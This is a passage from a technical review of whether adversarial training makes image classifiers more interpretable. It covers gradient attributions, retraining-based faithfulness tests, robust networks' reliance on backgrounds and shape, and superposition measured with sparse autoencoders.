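Results from occlusion, one of the five methods, suggest that the highlighted patch isn't purely an error. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures the change in the class score, without using gradients. If it marks the patch, then covering the patch probably changes the standard network's score, though not by enough to change the answer. In that case the standard network responds to the patch a little, and the robust one responds less.

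### Feature leakage in ten coordinates

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the dataset. Each input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and equals the label, and the other nine are zero. The last five are therefore never informative, like the parts of an image where a digit never appears. Take the input with a 1 in the third coordinate and the label +1:

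$$x=(0,0,1,0,0,\;0,0,0,0,0)$$

The theorem concerns a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, in the limit of infinitely many units. An earlier result shows that if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin, meaning that the score of the least certain example is as far on the correct side as it can be. Shah and colleagues found one such classifier explicitly. Up to a constant factor, its score is

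$$f(x)=\max(0,\,1+s)-\max(0,\,1-s),\qquad s=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

For the example, s is 1 and the score is 2, which is correctly positive. But the score depends on the first five coordinates only through their sum, so the gradient has the same size on all five. The gradient is zero on the last five, which correctly rules out the coordinates that never matter, but it does not show that the third one decided this answer. The same holds in the full theorem, where each coordinate is replaced by a block of several numbers with a little noise. Networks with 10,000 hidden units, trained in the ordinary way, behaved as the theorem predicts.

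This classifier is also easy to attack. With an l-infinity budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower all five coordinates at once, which brings s from 1 down to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and makes the answer wrong. Adversarial training has to find a different function. Shah and colleagues could not derive it, but they conjecture this form, again up to a constant factor:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\Big[\max(0,\,3x_i-1)-\max(0,\,-3x_i-1)\Big]$$

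Here a coordinate contributes only when its size exceeds 1/3. The score for the example is again 2, but the gradient is now 3 on the third coordinate and zero on the other nine. Under the same attack, the third coordinate falls to 0.65 and contributes 0.95. The other four fall to −0.35 and contribute −0.05 each, so the score is 0.75 and the answer is still right.

The conjecture can't be exactly right as stated, because it is meant to hold for budgets close to 0.5, and with ten coordinates an attack larger than 0.4 would defeat this function. The general idea has better support, because networks that the group adversarially trained with a budget of 0.35 had gradients concentrated on the deciding coordinate. So for this problem, there is a proof that standard training can cause leakage, but the evidence that adversarial training removes it consists only of experiments and a plausible formula.

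### Local sensitivity and relevance to the image

Both gradients in the example are exact, but they measure local sensitivity, which again differs from contribution. In the standard network, a small increase in the first coordinate would change the score as much as the same increase in the third, although the first coordinate is zero and contributes nothing.

Adversarial training changes the function rather than correcting a faulty explanation of it. In the changed function, the parts of the input where a small change would affect the score are more often the parts that produced it. A simpler remedy in the toy problem is to multiply the standard network's gradient by the input, which leaves only the third coordinate because the input's other coordinates are zero. This doesn't carry over to BlockMNIST, where the uninformative patch has non-zero pixels. Integrated gradients include such a multiplication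 and still highlighted that patch.

The robust gradient also misses the first coordinate's influence. It is zero there, yet setting that coordinate to −1 would lower the conjectured network's score from 2 to 0. A change to the coordinate has no effect until it exceeds 1/3, so the derivative doesn't reflect it. The robust gradient is better for showing an overseer what produced an answer, but the standard gradient might be better for showing what could overturn it, since it at least marks all five coordinates where contrary evidence could appear.

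### Limits of retraining

DiffROAR and ROAR both assume that a network trained on altered images learns the same features as the original. Shah and colleagues call this assumption the major limitation of both methods, but support it with earlier findings that networks of the same design tend to learn similar things. These findings are reasonable evidence for the assumption when both networks are standard, but weaker evidence when newly trained networks are used to judge a robust one, since adversarial training is supposed to change which features a network uses.

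*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example in which an attribution gets the best possible ROAR score but contains no information about the model. Each input consists of two coin flips, and the label equals the first. Suppose an attribution method marks the flip that the model is estimated to rely on, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Replacing all these attributions with one that always marks the first flip, whatever the model, achieves this score, because a new model trained without that flip can only guess.

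Song and colleagues found something similar on real images when they blurred attribution maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a variant that fills in removed pixels more carefully. This is apparently because using a blurred map removes whole patches, which are harder to reconstruct from their surroundings than scattered pixels. On a set of bird photographs, a new network was 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate when the missing half was a single rectangle in a random position.

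Robust networks tend to have smoother gradients, so part of their advantage in retraining tests could come from the shape of the removed regions. This may affect DiffROAR less, because the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels of a smooth map both form patches, and subtracting one accuracy from the other should cancel some of the effect, though not all of it. Objects are usually near the centre of a photograph, so a smooth map that favoured the centre could score above zero for any network. BlockMNIST is therefore stronger evidence than the scores on photographs, although it is a much simpler problem.

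### Testing the original network

An alternative is to remove pixels and measure how the original network's output changes, without retraining. This brings back the problem of unfamiliar images, which adversarial training does not necessarily solve. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this test requires a different kind of robustness. If the sky is irrelevant to whether an animal is a camel, painting the sky grey should not change the network's answer. That is a large change to a region without evidence, whereas adversarial training teaches a network to resist small changes everywhere, including on the camel.

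They prove that if an ideal classifier has this other kind of robustness and no part of the evidence duplicates another, the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classifier's output is exactly the informative part of the image. The theorem does not imply that an adversarially trained network has this kind of robustness.

In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) describe another problem with using this method to compare different networks. They ran nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet networks and scored the results in four ways. One score, Deletion, removes pixels in order of importance and averages the probability of the class as they are removed, so lower is better. Another, Insertion, adds the pixels back to a blank image in the same order, so higher is better. Robust networks scored better in every comparison on Deletion but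 worse in every one on Insertion.

The likely reason is that robust networks are less confident to begin with. The standard ResNet-50 gave its answers an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. If removing pixels brings both probabilities down to zero in a straight line, the average over the removal is about 0.45 for the standard network and 0.28 for the robust one. The robust network scores better on Deletion even if the two attributions are identical. Across the networks, the average Deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with average confidence. Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either score to compare networks that differ in confidence, which rules out most comparisons between standard and robust ones.

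### Dependence on the attribution method

Their other two scores don't depend on confidence. They measure whether an attribution falls on the object, using boxes that people drew around it. One is based on whether the highest-ranked pixel is inside this box, and the other on whether a box fitted to the attribution overlaps enough with it.

By these measures, robust networks did significantly better with the three methods based on input gradients: the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates each pixel's average contribution over many combinations of pixels. They did no better with class activation maps, or with methods that hide parts of the image and observe the effect on the output. Aggarwal and colleagues found a gain with activation maps on bird photographs, so these maps may sometimes benefit too. But adversarial training mostly seems to help the methods that performed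 badly without it. Averaged over ten standard and robust networks, GradCAM, a widely used kind of activation map, located the object in 62% of images and the plain gradient in 47%.

An overseer who only wants to know roughly where in an image the evidence lies can therefore probably use an activation map on a standard network. This avoids a large loss of accuracy, since the standard ResNet-50 was 76% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and the robust one was 56% accurate. Training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images may be a compromise. Two networks trained this way were 77% accurate and located objects better than the standard network, though not as well as the fully robust one. The results on locating objects, like those of any test that uses boxes, depend on the assumption that the evidence is on the object.

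### Sparse and stable attributions

Other studies test properties that make an attribution easier to use, without directly testing whether it is right. One such property is sparsity, the concentration of the attribution on few pixels. Researchers usually measure it with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when one pixel out of many has the entire score. For four pixels, scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0 and scores of (0, 0, 0, 1) give 0.75.

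*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows why adversarial training should increase sparsity in a single-layer network. If a feature's weight has the correct sign, the expected change in the weight's size at each training step is at most proportional to a − ε, where a is the strength of the feature's association with the label and ε is the l-infinity budget. With an ε of 0.1, the weight of a feature with a strength of 0.4 can keep growing, while the weight of one with a strength of 0.03 shrinks towards zero. This result requires the feature to be independent of the others once the label is known. Integrated gradients in such a network are proportional to the weights times the change in the input, so features with no weight get no attribution. The sparser attribution is accurate because the network has stopped using the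 weak features.

The effect also appeared in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the Gini index of integrated gradients by 0.081 and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, a standard way to make them sparse, raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. In single-layer models on two tables of non-image data, the penalty did almost as well as adversarial training. So in deep networks, the sparser attributions probably don't come simply from sparser weights.

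The other property is stability, meaning that an attribution changes little when the input does. Chalasani and colleagues proved that for single-layer networks with the usual losses, training for stable attributions and adversarial training are the same thing:

$$L(x,y)+\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\|_1=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y)$$

IG(x, x′) is the vector of integrated gradients of the loss between the image x and a nearby image x′, and it stands in for the change in the attribution. Its entries sum to the difference in loss. The worst attack on a single-layer network moves every feature in the harmful direction, so all the entries have the same sign and their absolute values sum to the increase in loss. In a deep network, the entries can have different signs and partly cancel, and the theorem doesn't apply.

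Sparsity and stability are not by themselves evidence that an attribution is faithful. An attribution that marked the same pixel in every image would be as sparse and stable as possible. Shah and colleagues add that an accurate explanation of an unstable network has to be unstable too.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies find smaller and less consistent gains. Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*, trained networks to recognise American and German traffic signs, which are mostly small, low-resolution images. On the American signs, adversarial training made attributions slightly less sparse, lowering the Gini index by 0.03 to 0.05 depending on the method. On the German signs, it raised the index by 0.01 to 0.03. With a budget ten times larger, the maps for American signs looked sparser to the researchers, but a test on a ResNet showed no increase in the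 index.

Suwal and colleagues also tested faithfulness on the American signs with ROAD, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and fills the gaps with noisy estimates from the surrounding pixels. Accuracy fell more steeply for most networks with 10% to 20% of their weights pruned than for either the standard or the adversarially trained network. They conclude that pruning makes explanations more faithful. But accuracy can also fall steeply because a network is more sensitive to missing pixels, so the comparison doesn't measure the quality of the attributions alone.

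Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used ROAD on three datasets, including ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives scores for standard networks, then for adversarially trained ones. Higher scores mean sparser or more faithful attributions.

| Dataset | Sparsity of the gradient (Gini) | Faithfulness of the gradient (ROAD) | Faithfulness of integrated gradients (ROAD) |
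|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.42, 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.33, 0.40 |

Adversarial training made the gradient much sparser on two datasets, but the gradient's faithfulness improved only slightly on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the others. The faithfulness of integrated gradients improved more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, but didn't improve on Fashion-MNIST. The ImageNette network was a weak test of robustness, since its accuracy under attack was only 12%. These gains are far less dramatic than the change of sign that Shah and colleagues found with retraining. The two tests measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but the large effect depends at least partly on the choice of test.

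The results on stability were also mixed. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to an image without changing the network's answer, attributions changed less in robust networks than in standard ones. But they changed more relative to the change in the class scores. This may be partly because adversarial training makes the scores change less, so the same change in attribution is larger by comparison.

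They also showed gradient maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. The students rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that they trusted the classification based on the map. The ratings averaged 2.02 for standard networks and 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training had changed the gradient's faithfulness by only −0.01 on Fashion-MNIST and +0.03 on CIFAR-10. Trust therefore rose by about one point with almost no measured gain in faithfulness, and the ratings did not measure whether the maps would help students recognise a wrong answer.

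## Robust models' reliance on image backgrounds

A gradient map is a reason to trust a network's answer only if it correctly shows what decided the answer and that was a good basis for deciding. If a network classifies a bird as a gull because there is sea behind it, a faithful map will highlight the sea, but the network will still misclassify a gull in a car park.

Faithful attributions would therefore be less useful to an overseer if adversarial training also made networks base their predictions on worse features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found evidence that it sometimes does. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, they report that adversarially trained networks often rely more on image backgrounds than standard ones do.

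### Core and spurious features

A core feature makes an input belong to its class, while a spurious feature merely accompanies the class in the data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalizes this distinction by splitting an input into two parts. For a given label, the core part has the same distribution in training as in later use, while the distribution of the spurious part changes. For example, gulls look much the same everywhere, but the share of gull photographs that show the sea depends on who took them. By this definition, a background is harmless as long as its link with the class does not change.

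Backgrounds are often easier to learn than objects. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) attributes image classifiers' dependence on backgrounds partly to a bias towards simple features, and tries to reduce that dependence.

### Why robust training can favour a spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues analysed linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. In their set-up, the true number depends only on core features, plus some noise, and all the features are Gaussian. An attacker changes the features, within a budget ε in the l_p norm, to make the squared error as large as possible. They proved that the expected loss of a model with weights θ is

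$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta)=\Big(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\Big)\sigma_\theta^2+\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\Big)^2,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of the model's error on unaltered inputs, and ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest the attacker can shift the prediction. For an l2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the l2 norm of the weights. For an l-infinity attack, it is the l1 norm, the sum of their absolute values. Without an attack, the loss is σ_θ², and the best model puts no weight on the spurious features.

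Suppose a linear model predicts a number from two features. The core feature has a variance of 1, and the spurious feature is the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The number to predict is the core feature plus separate noise of the same size. Weights of (1, 0) use only the core feature, while weights of (0.5, 0.5) use both equally. Without an attack, the equal weights do slightly worse, with a loss of 0.0125 instead of 0.01.

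An l2 attack with a budget of 0.5 reverses the order. Against weights of (1, 0), the attacker uses the whole budget on the core feature and shifts the prediction by 0.5. Against (0.5, 0.5), the attacker has to divide the budget and can change each feature by about 0.35, which shifts the prediction by only 0.35. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) therefore lowers the l2 norm of the weights from 1 to 0.71 and the loss from 0.34 to 0.20. An l-infinity attacker can change both features by 0.5 at once, so sharing the weight gives no protection. The l1 norm stays at 1, and the loss rises slightly, from 0.34 to 0.35.

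That changes if the spurious feature is scaled up by a factor of three, because a weight of one third on it alone then predicts almost as well as the core feature. The l1 norm of (0, 1/3) is only 0.33, and the loss under the l-infinity attack is about 0.09. The attacker's budget is small compared with the scaled feature, so robust training strongly favours the spurious feature.

Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. As the attack budget grew, training against l1 and l2 attacks put a larger share of the squared weights on the spurious features. Training against l-infinity attacks had this effect only when they scaled up the spurious features. When they disturbed the correlation between core and spurious features, robust models that used all five features did worse than robust models restricted to the core ones.

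The l1 norm also tends to concentrate weight on few features, which fits the sparse attributions that Chalasani and colleagues found after l-infinity training. However, *Releasing Inequality Phenomenon in ℓ∞-norm Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (2023) describes earlier work in which networks trained this way were more vulnerable than standard ones to noise on the few pixels with the highest attributions.

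The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is reasonable for backgrounds but not for, say, the colour of an object. It also starts from a standard model that ignores spurious features completely, which real networks don't. The theory suggests why robust training might increase the use of backgrounds, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

Whether adversarial training increases or decreases a classifier's reliance on spurious features depends on the data and the type of perturbation. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that usually does. When the spurious feature's correlation with the label was moderate, training on l-infinity perturbations reduced reliance on that feature over a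 wide range of settings. When the correlation was very strong, it did so only if the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious one. Training on l2 perturbations brought no consistent improvement.

A result from Chalasani and colleagues suggests why. In single-layer networks, robust training in effect subtracts the perturbation budget from the strength of each feature's association with the label. If the core feature has a strength of 1, a spurious feature of the same size that matches the label 80% of the time has a strength of 0.6. A budget of 0.1 reduces these to 0.9 and 0.5, so the spurious feature drops from 60% of the core feature's strength to 56%. If the spurious feature is three times as large, its strength falls from 1.8 to 1.7, which raises it from 180% of the core feature's strength to 189%. Wang, Pan and Wang tested their theory only on synthetic data with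 two features, because it is hard to measure how well a background separates the classes in real photographs.

### Tests on 20 robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, one ResNet-18 and one ResNet-50 for each of five l2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five l-infinity budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

ImageNet-9 contains ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes. In two versions of the dataset, the objects are pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from another photograph of the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. Because both versions involve pasting, the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, measures how much a network loses when the background no longer fits the object. Accuracy fell by 18.9% in relative terms for the ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 budget of 5, compared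 with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

Waterbirds is a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land and water. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, compared with half in the test set. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network fixed, trained a new final layer to tell land birds from water birds, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

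Two further tests add noise to part of a photograph. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise elsewhere, the network is sensitive mainly to the object. One test uses RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes with every object outlined. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) introduced this dataset. The other test uses Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks core regions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

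| Test | Networks trained with l2 budgets | Networks trained with l-infinity budgets |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 have a larger background gap than the standard network | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 have a larger gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds | 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Relative sensitivity to the object falls as the budget rises | Also falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Relative sensitivity to core regions falls as the budget rises | Does not fall |

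Moayeri and colleagues suggest that scale explains the l-infinity exception on Salient ImageNet-1M. With 1,000 classes, a small change may be enough to make one class's background resemble another's, whereas ten coarse classes have more distinct backgrounds. This fits the theory, but they didn't measure the scales. The number of classes also wasn't the only difference between the tests, because the RIVAL10 test required a new final layer while the Salient ImageNet-1M test used the original networks.

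The last test used ObjectNet, a set of photos people took of household objects in their own homes, at unusual angles and in unusual places. Robust networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on it than standard ones did. On ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions to the whole image, the fraction was roughly constant. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that robust networks do worse specifically when the usual correlations no longer hold. But ObjectNet also changes rotation and viewpoint, so the result is weaker evidence about backgrounds than the results from the pasted images.

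Low accuracy could also explain all of this. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites an earlier finding that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, and robust models are less accurate. Moayeri and colleagues had no standard network of equally low accuracy as a control. However, their l2 networks show the effect far more consistently than their l-infinity networks of similar accuracy. For example, the ResNet-50s with the largest budgets score 56.1% (l2) and 54.5% (l-infinity) on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Low accuracy can't easily explain the difference between the two types, which the theory predicts.

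The l2 result also held for a wider ResNet and five other network designs. Some l-infinity versions of the wider ResNet had smaller gaps than the standard version. The theory can explain why l-infinity training might leave a spurious feature unused, but not why it would reduce an existing reliance on one. So the claim that robust models rely more on backgrounds is well supported for l2 training but doubtful for l-infinity training, which is more common.

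### When a spurious feature makes a network robust

A spurious feature can even protect a network from attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red for five of the classes and green for the other five, with a few exceptions, and trained standard networks on them. When the test images were tinted too, networks trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate under attack. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on unaltered images. The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about eight times the usual l-infinity budget of 8/255, so an attacker limited to that budget could hardly remove it.

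*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) found something similar without adding anything to the images. Simple frequency patterns are enough to identify some ImageNet classes, and four models were more accurate under attack on those classes than on others.

These results can be reconciled with Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, though the two seem to conflict. Adversarial training penalises features for being fragile, whether or not they are spurious. The irrelevant patterns in that account are faint enough for an attacker to reverse within the perturbation budget. A blue sky is just as irrelevant to whether something is an aeroplane, but no small perturbation will turn it into a forest.

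### Shape and texture

Other experiments suggest that robust networks rely on cues more like the ones people use. People recognise objects mainly by shape, but Robert Geirhos and colleagues had reported that standard ImageNet networks rely mainly on texture. They used "cue-conflict" images, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, for which the answer "cat" indicates reliance on shape and "elephant" reliance on texture.

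Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, repainted test photographs in the style of random paintings, which changes textures but keeps outlines. They counted only photographs that a network had classified correctly before the change. On Tiny ImageNet, the standard network still recognised 7.3% of them, and nine adversarially trained networks recognised between 15.1% and 21.1%. The gain was smaller on Caltech-256, another set of object photographs, where the standard network recognised 16.8% and the adversarially trained ones between 19.8% and 22.5%. A deliberately undertrained standard network did no better than the fully trained one on either set, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the gain. When Zhang and Zhu instead cut photographs into squares and shuffled the squares, which destroys shape but keeps texture, adversarially trained networks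 usually lost more accuracy than standard ones.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared three pairs of robust and standard networks on the cue-conflict images. When the answer matched one of the two cues, it matched the shape 67% of the time for robust networks and 25% for standard ones. A robust ResNet-50 also recognised 22% of silhouettes, compared with 4% for a standard one. Silhouettes have no background, so the robust network can evidently recognise some objects by their outline alone, though not many.

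The shift towards shape has replicated well. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found it with both norms and in transformers. Their standard ResNet-50 classified 17% of the cue-conflict images by shape, the robust ones 43% to 44%, and people 78%. Adversarial training also made the networks worse at some things that people do fairly well, reducing the ResNet-50's accuracy on low-contrast images from 84% to about 30%.

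None of this contradicts the background results, because a network can prefer an object's outline to its texture and still use the background. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that images in the cue-conflict test have the conflicting texture all over the background as well as on the object, which gives texture an advantage. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every model it tested chose shape more often when the background texture was less prominent. Part of what adversarial training improves may therefore be resistance to fine patterns spread across the image. Natural backgrounds often consist of broad areas of colour, such as grass or sky, which a small perturbation can't erase. A network could plausibly ignore elephant-skin texture around a cat and still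 rely on the green grass behind a horse.

Burgert and colleagues also question whether standard networks were ever biased towards texture. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of making cues compete. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they shuffled small patches of the image, so it seems to depend mostly on the shapes of small parts. Their main comparison didn't include adversarially trained networks, so it is unclear how large the shift would be if measured this way.

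*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) compares shape with scenery more directly. It plots how networks internally represent pictures in which the elements of a scene together form an abstract shape. An adversarially trained network grouped the pictures mainly by scene, as a standard one did. Networks trained on repainted photographs also grouped them by scene, despite high shape scores on the cue-conflict test. The plots show that a preference for shape on one test need not carry over to another, but they don't show that adversarial training increases the influence of scenery.

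Shape is not always a core feature either. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s and found that shape bias did not reliably predict how well a network performed on new kinds of images. On a set of photographs that usually mislead networks through spurious cues, only networks with a strong texture bias improved much. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that the misleading cues in these photographs have more to do with shape.

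### Clear pictures of the wrong reason

In Zhang and Zhu's gradient maps of robust networks, the bright pixels follow the outline of the dog or the cup, but even when such a map is accurate, the background can matter more than the object. Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels with a gradient of 1 each, and the background covers 9,000 pixels with a gradient of 0.2 each. The object looks five times as bright. But if the score is linear, raising every object pixel by one unit changes it by 1,000, while doing the same to the background changes it by 1,800. A viewer would naturally conclude that the network relies mainly on the object, because the bright pixels stand out and the dim ones are hard to add up by eye.

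Generated images can mislead in a similar way. A recognisable gull shows that gull features raise the score, but not how much they raise it compared with the sea. Since gulls often live by the sea, a viewer is unlikely to find the water suspicious. High DiffROAR scores don't rule out reliance on the background either, because spurious pixels also help to predict the class.

A robust network's spurious features may be easier to notice than a standard network's, because adversarial training mostly leaves features that people can see. For example, when Santurkar and colleagues used a robust network to generate images of horses, the images included blue sky. The same method would probably have produced something like static from a standard network, and the sky could have influenced that network's answers without anyone knowing.

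Detecting a model's reliance on backgrounds is useful because correcting it can take little compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the final layer of a standard ResNet-50, using images with swapped backgrounds. The retrained model relied less on backgrounds and lost very little accuracy on the original photographs.

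## Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

Attributions and generated images relate a network's output to its input. To check how the layers in between produce an answer, an overseer has to understand the network's internal activations. The third step of the optimistic argument is that these activations are simpler in robust models. The most specific version of this claim is about superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. On this account, superposition makes networks both hard to understand and easy to attack, so training a network to resist attacks should also make it easier to understand.

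### How interference helps an attacker

A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a 20-dimensional space. Suppose the layer represents each feature of the input, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in this space, and the point lies further along a direction when the feature is stronger. At most 20 directions can be perpendicular to one another. If the layer represents 100 features, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so a later layer that reads off one feature also picks up a little of others, which is called interference.

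Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Only a few features then interfere at once, their contributions partly cancel, and a ReLU with a negative bias can set the small remainder to zero. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks and pointed out that an attacker can make the contributions add up instead. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1, and aᵢ is the feature's strength, the reading for a target feature t is

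$$a_t+\sum_{i\neq t}a_i\,(w_i\cdot w_t)$$

Suppose 100 features have strengths between 0 and 1, and their directions are spread evenly over 20 dimensions. Two directions then typically overlap (wᵢ·wₜ) by about 0.2 or −0.2. If an ordinary input contains five other features at strength 0.5 each, every one of them adds about 0.1 or −0.1 to the target's reading. Their total is typically around 0.2 or −0.2, and a bias of −0.3 would usually remove it.

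An attacker could change each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, up if its overlap with the target is positive and down if it is negative. Each change adds 0.01 to the reading, but together they raise it by 0.99, almost as if the target feature were fully present. The combined change has an l2 length of about 0.5. Without superposition, a change of that length could raise the reading by at most 0.5, and only by altering the target feature.

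In this example, the attacker sets the features directly. An attacker who alters a photograph controls only the pixels, and can change a later layer's features only through the layers before it.

### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can measure the overlaps directly. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained image classifier, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sparse sum of learned features:

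$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Here zᵢ is the strength of learned feature i and dᵢ is its direction. The SAE usually has several times as many learned features as the layer has dimensions. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most strengths at zero. To keep them at zero, some SAEs penalize the sum of the strengths, while TopK SAEs use only the k largest for each input.

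An accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the SAE has found the network's features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even when activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly. For example, suppose a layer has one feature with the direction (1, 0). An SAE could learn that direction, or it could learn (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which lie 60 degrees on either side of it. These two add up to (1, 0), so the reconstruction is exact even though neither is the layer's feature.

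As a further caution, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that SAEs whose directions hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Toy models with 100 features

Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed. They also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition but eliminated it only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input.

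Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis took this further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Researchers trained 30 networks on features of varying sparsity. Networks trained on sparser features represented more of them and were generally easier to attack. For one type of attack, vulnerability had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of features per hidden unit.

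To test whether robustness in turn affects superposition, Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, limiting the l2 norm of each attack to 10% of the input's norm. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained networks represented fewer features per unit. In one pair of networks that they examined closely, the mean interference between features was about half as large in the robust network as in the standard one.

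Gorton and Lewis suspect that, even in these networks, the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. The robust networks were often harder to attack than their number of features per unit would predict. Vulnerability also dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, activating one feature pushes the reading for the other below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

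### Better reconstruction in robust ResNet-18s

Gorton and Lewis then compared a standard ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with three that were adversarially trained on it, with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on the outputs of each network's four main stages, after rescaling the activations so that differences in size would not affect the comparison. With the same number of features allowed per input (8, 16 or 32), the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a similar but small effect in the language model GPT-2, where reconstruction error was 2.65% lower after adversarial training.

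From this, Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust networks have less superposition. They reason that a layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, more of them active on each input, and more overlapping features that the SAE can confuse. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

An SAE's error could also be lower because the layer uses fewer features at a time, even if it has just as many features overall and no less superposition. Suppose two layers each have 64 dimensions and 64 perpendicular features of equal strength, so neither has any superposition. The first layer uses 16 features on each image and the second uses 8. An SAE that can use 8 features per image can reconstruct the second layer perfectly, but will miss half of the squared length of the first layer's activations.

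Robust training could also make activations less noisy or concentrate most of their variation in a few directions, and either would make them easier for an SAE to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested such alternatives. A standard network with similarly low accuracy would be a useful control, because a network that distinguishes fewer things may have activations that are easier to reconstruct, however it was trained.

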